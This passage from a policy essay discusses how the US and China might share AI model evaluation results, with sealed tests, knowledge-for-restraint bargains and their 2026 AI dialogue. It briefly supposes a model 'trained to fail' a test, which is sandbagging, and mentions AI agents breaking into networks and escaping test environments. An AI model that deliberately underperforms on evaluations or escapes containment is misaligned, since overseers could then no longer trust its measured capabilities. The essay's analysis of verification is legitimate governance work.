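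The exercise would also be cheap. AISI estimates that a run of GLM-5.2 on The Last Ones costs $46, so 42 runs by each team would cost about $3,900 in all. That many runs would give the teams a good chance of noticing a large difference in success rates. Someone would still have to build a network that each government was willing to show the other. The two sides would gain a shared measure and some practice in using it. The main drawback is that neither would get any assurance about what the other keeps secret, including the unreleased American models that probably worry Beijing most.

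**Testing closed models jointly** could provide that assurance, but with much greater risks. Visitors who watched a model break into a network would see its best techniques. If it found a new flaw in real software, both governments would learn of it simultaneously, and each would have to decide whether to trust the other to report it. The developer would also fear that visitors might steal the model.

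An information barrier might reduce the exposure. The two governments could agree on a test and run the model inside a sealed computer that reported only whether the model had succeeded in, say, more than half its attempts. Neither side would see the model's files or the steps it took. The visiting side could choose the test network at random from a large set shortly before the run, so that the developer couldn't prepare for it.

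Such a barrier would have the same weakness as the warhead version, because the result is useless if the host submits the wrong object. The host could submit an older model, or one trained to fail. A cryptographic fingerprint, a short code calculated from a file, can show that the tested model is the same as one inspected later, but not that the host has nothing stronger. With warheads, inspectors can at least pick a missile at random, but a stronger AI model could be on any of thousands of computers.

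Joint testing of closed models is a poor first step for the United States and China. Washington reportedly hesitated in 2026 to let even Britain's testers see new American models before release. Comparing results on an open model would be much safer. If the two teams couldn't agree on its score, a sealed test of a secret model would be unlikely to work.

### Sharing knowledge in return for restraint

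All four options involve sharing results for their own sake, whereas *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary paper, proposes sharing knowledge as part of a bargain. The leading state would give its rival some of its discoveries, and in return the rival would agree not to pursue the most dangerous technology. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty contains a similar bargain, in which states that give up nuclear weapons receive help with civilian nuclear power, partly through the IAEA.

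Paying a rival to hold back works less well than sharing knowledge with it. Once the leader is far enough ahead, the rival can no longer threaten to race, so the leader has no reason to keep paying. The rival can foresee this, so it will refuse the deal. A single large payment also fails, because the rival can take the money and race anyway. Shared knowledge keeps the rival close enough to start racing again if the leader stops sharing, which gives the leader a reason to keep its word. In Stafford and Trager's model, sharing can work even when neither side can monitor the other perfectly.

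Whether such a bargain can work depends on the size of the gap between the leader and its rival, and a very large gap isn't always the safest. If early discoveries bring little benefit, the leader can persuade a rival to stay out if that rival is far enough behind. If early discoveries are valuable and the prize for winning is large, the rival has to be close enough to make the leader bargain, but not so close that it would rather try to win. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks China is close enough to believe it can catch up, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. If he is right, Beijing would want a lot in return for holding back.

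The nuclear record is encouraging but hard to interpret. Stafford and Trager note that about 40 countries could build nuclear weapons and only nine have. They think help with civilian nuclear technology was an important reason why Egypt and Ukraine have no nuclear weapons. But alliances also kept many countries from building a bomb, and critics say civilian help spread some of the skills needed to make one.

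The bargain is also unequal, since the leader may keep the technology its rival gives up. Many states accepted this with nuclear weapons, but China is a great power and probably wouldn't accept it with AI. American politics is another obstacle. VOA reports that Trump doesn't want to share the country's lead with China. Chinese developers who publish their models already share more than the leading American companies do.

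In a narrower version that uses test results, American officials would tell Chinese software makers about flaws found in model reviews, along with fixes, and Chinese developers would agree not to publish models that scored above a set level on a cyber test. The two sides could monitor this deal from outside, in Coe and Vaynman's terms, without inspecting laboratories, because everyone can see when a developer publishes a model and anyone can then test it. The deal would keep strong hacking tools away from criminals and smaller states for longer, but it wouldn't stop either military from using such models in private.

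### Where the US-China dialogue stands

China and the United States now have a place to discuss testing. They held a first dialogue on AI during trade talks in the United States in September, according to China's commerce ministry, quoted in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, reports that Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the dialogue. Trade officials therefore started these talks, not the agencies that test models.

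Later that month, during Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the two presidents agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) said the next round would be in November. The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Neither announcement included a promise to share test results. Bessent suggested that the talks could cover uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

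The American side, at least, added testing to the agenda on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent said in a speech in New York that he expected the two countries to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". This is the second of the four options, probably in a mild form, since best practices needn't include scores, tasks or harnesses.

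After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not launch major operations by itself. His account in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) doesn't mention testing models. A promise about human involvement is also very hard to verify, because an inspector would have to see how an army makes decisions, which no army would want to show a rival.

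The same meeting showed that the governments remain far apart. Xi called for closer coordination to prevent AI risks, and the details of the incident channel were still unsettled, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*. Trump told the other leaders there that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). That week, the Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent abroad.

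Officials set the next round of the dialogue for 27 November, according to 聯合新聞網, and Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

The incident channel may need some of the same groundwork as an exchange of test results. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other. He said technical staff, perhaps from existing AI safety institutes, would run the channel, and that its survival would depend on how well it protected sensitive information.

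Containment would be a sensible first subject for the talks on testing. After the break-ins of 2026, both governments have an interest in keeping AI agents inside their test networks, and sharing methods for doing so would give a rival very little help with an attack. It would also make reports through the incident channel easier to believe, because each government would know what precautions the other normally took.
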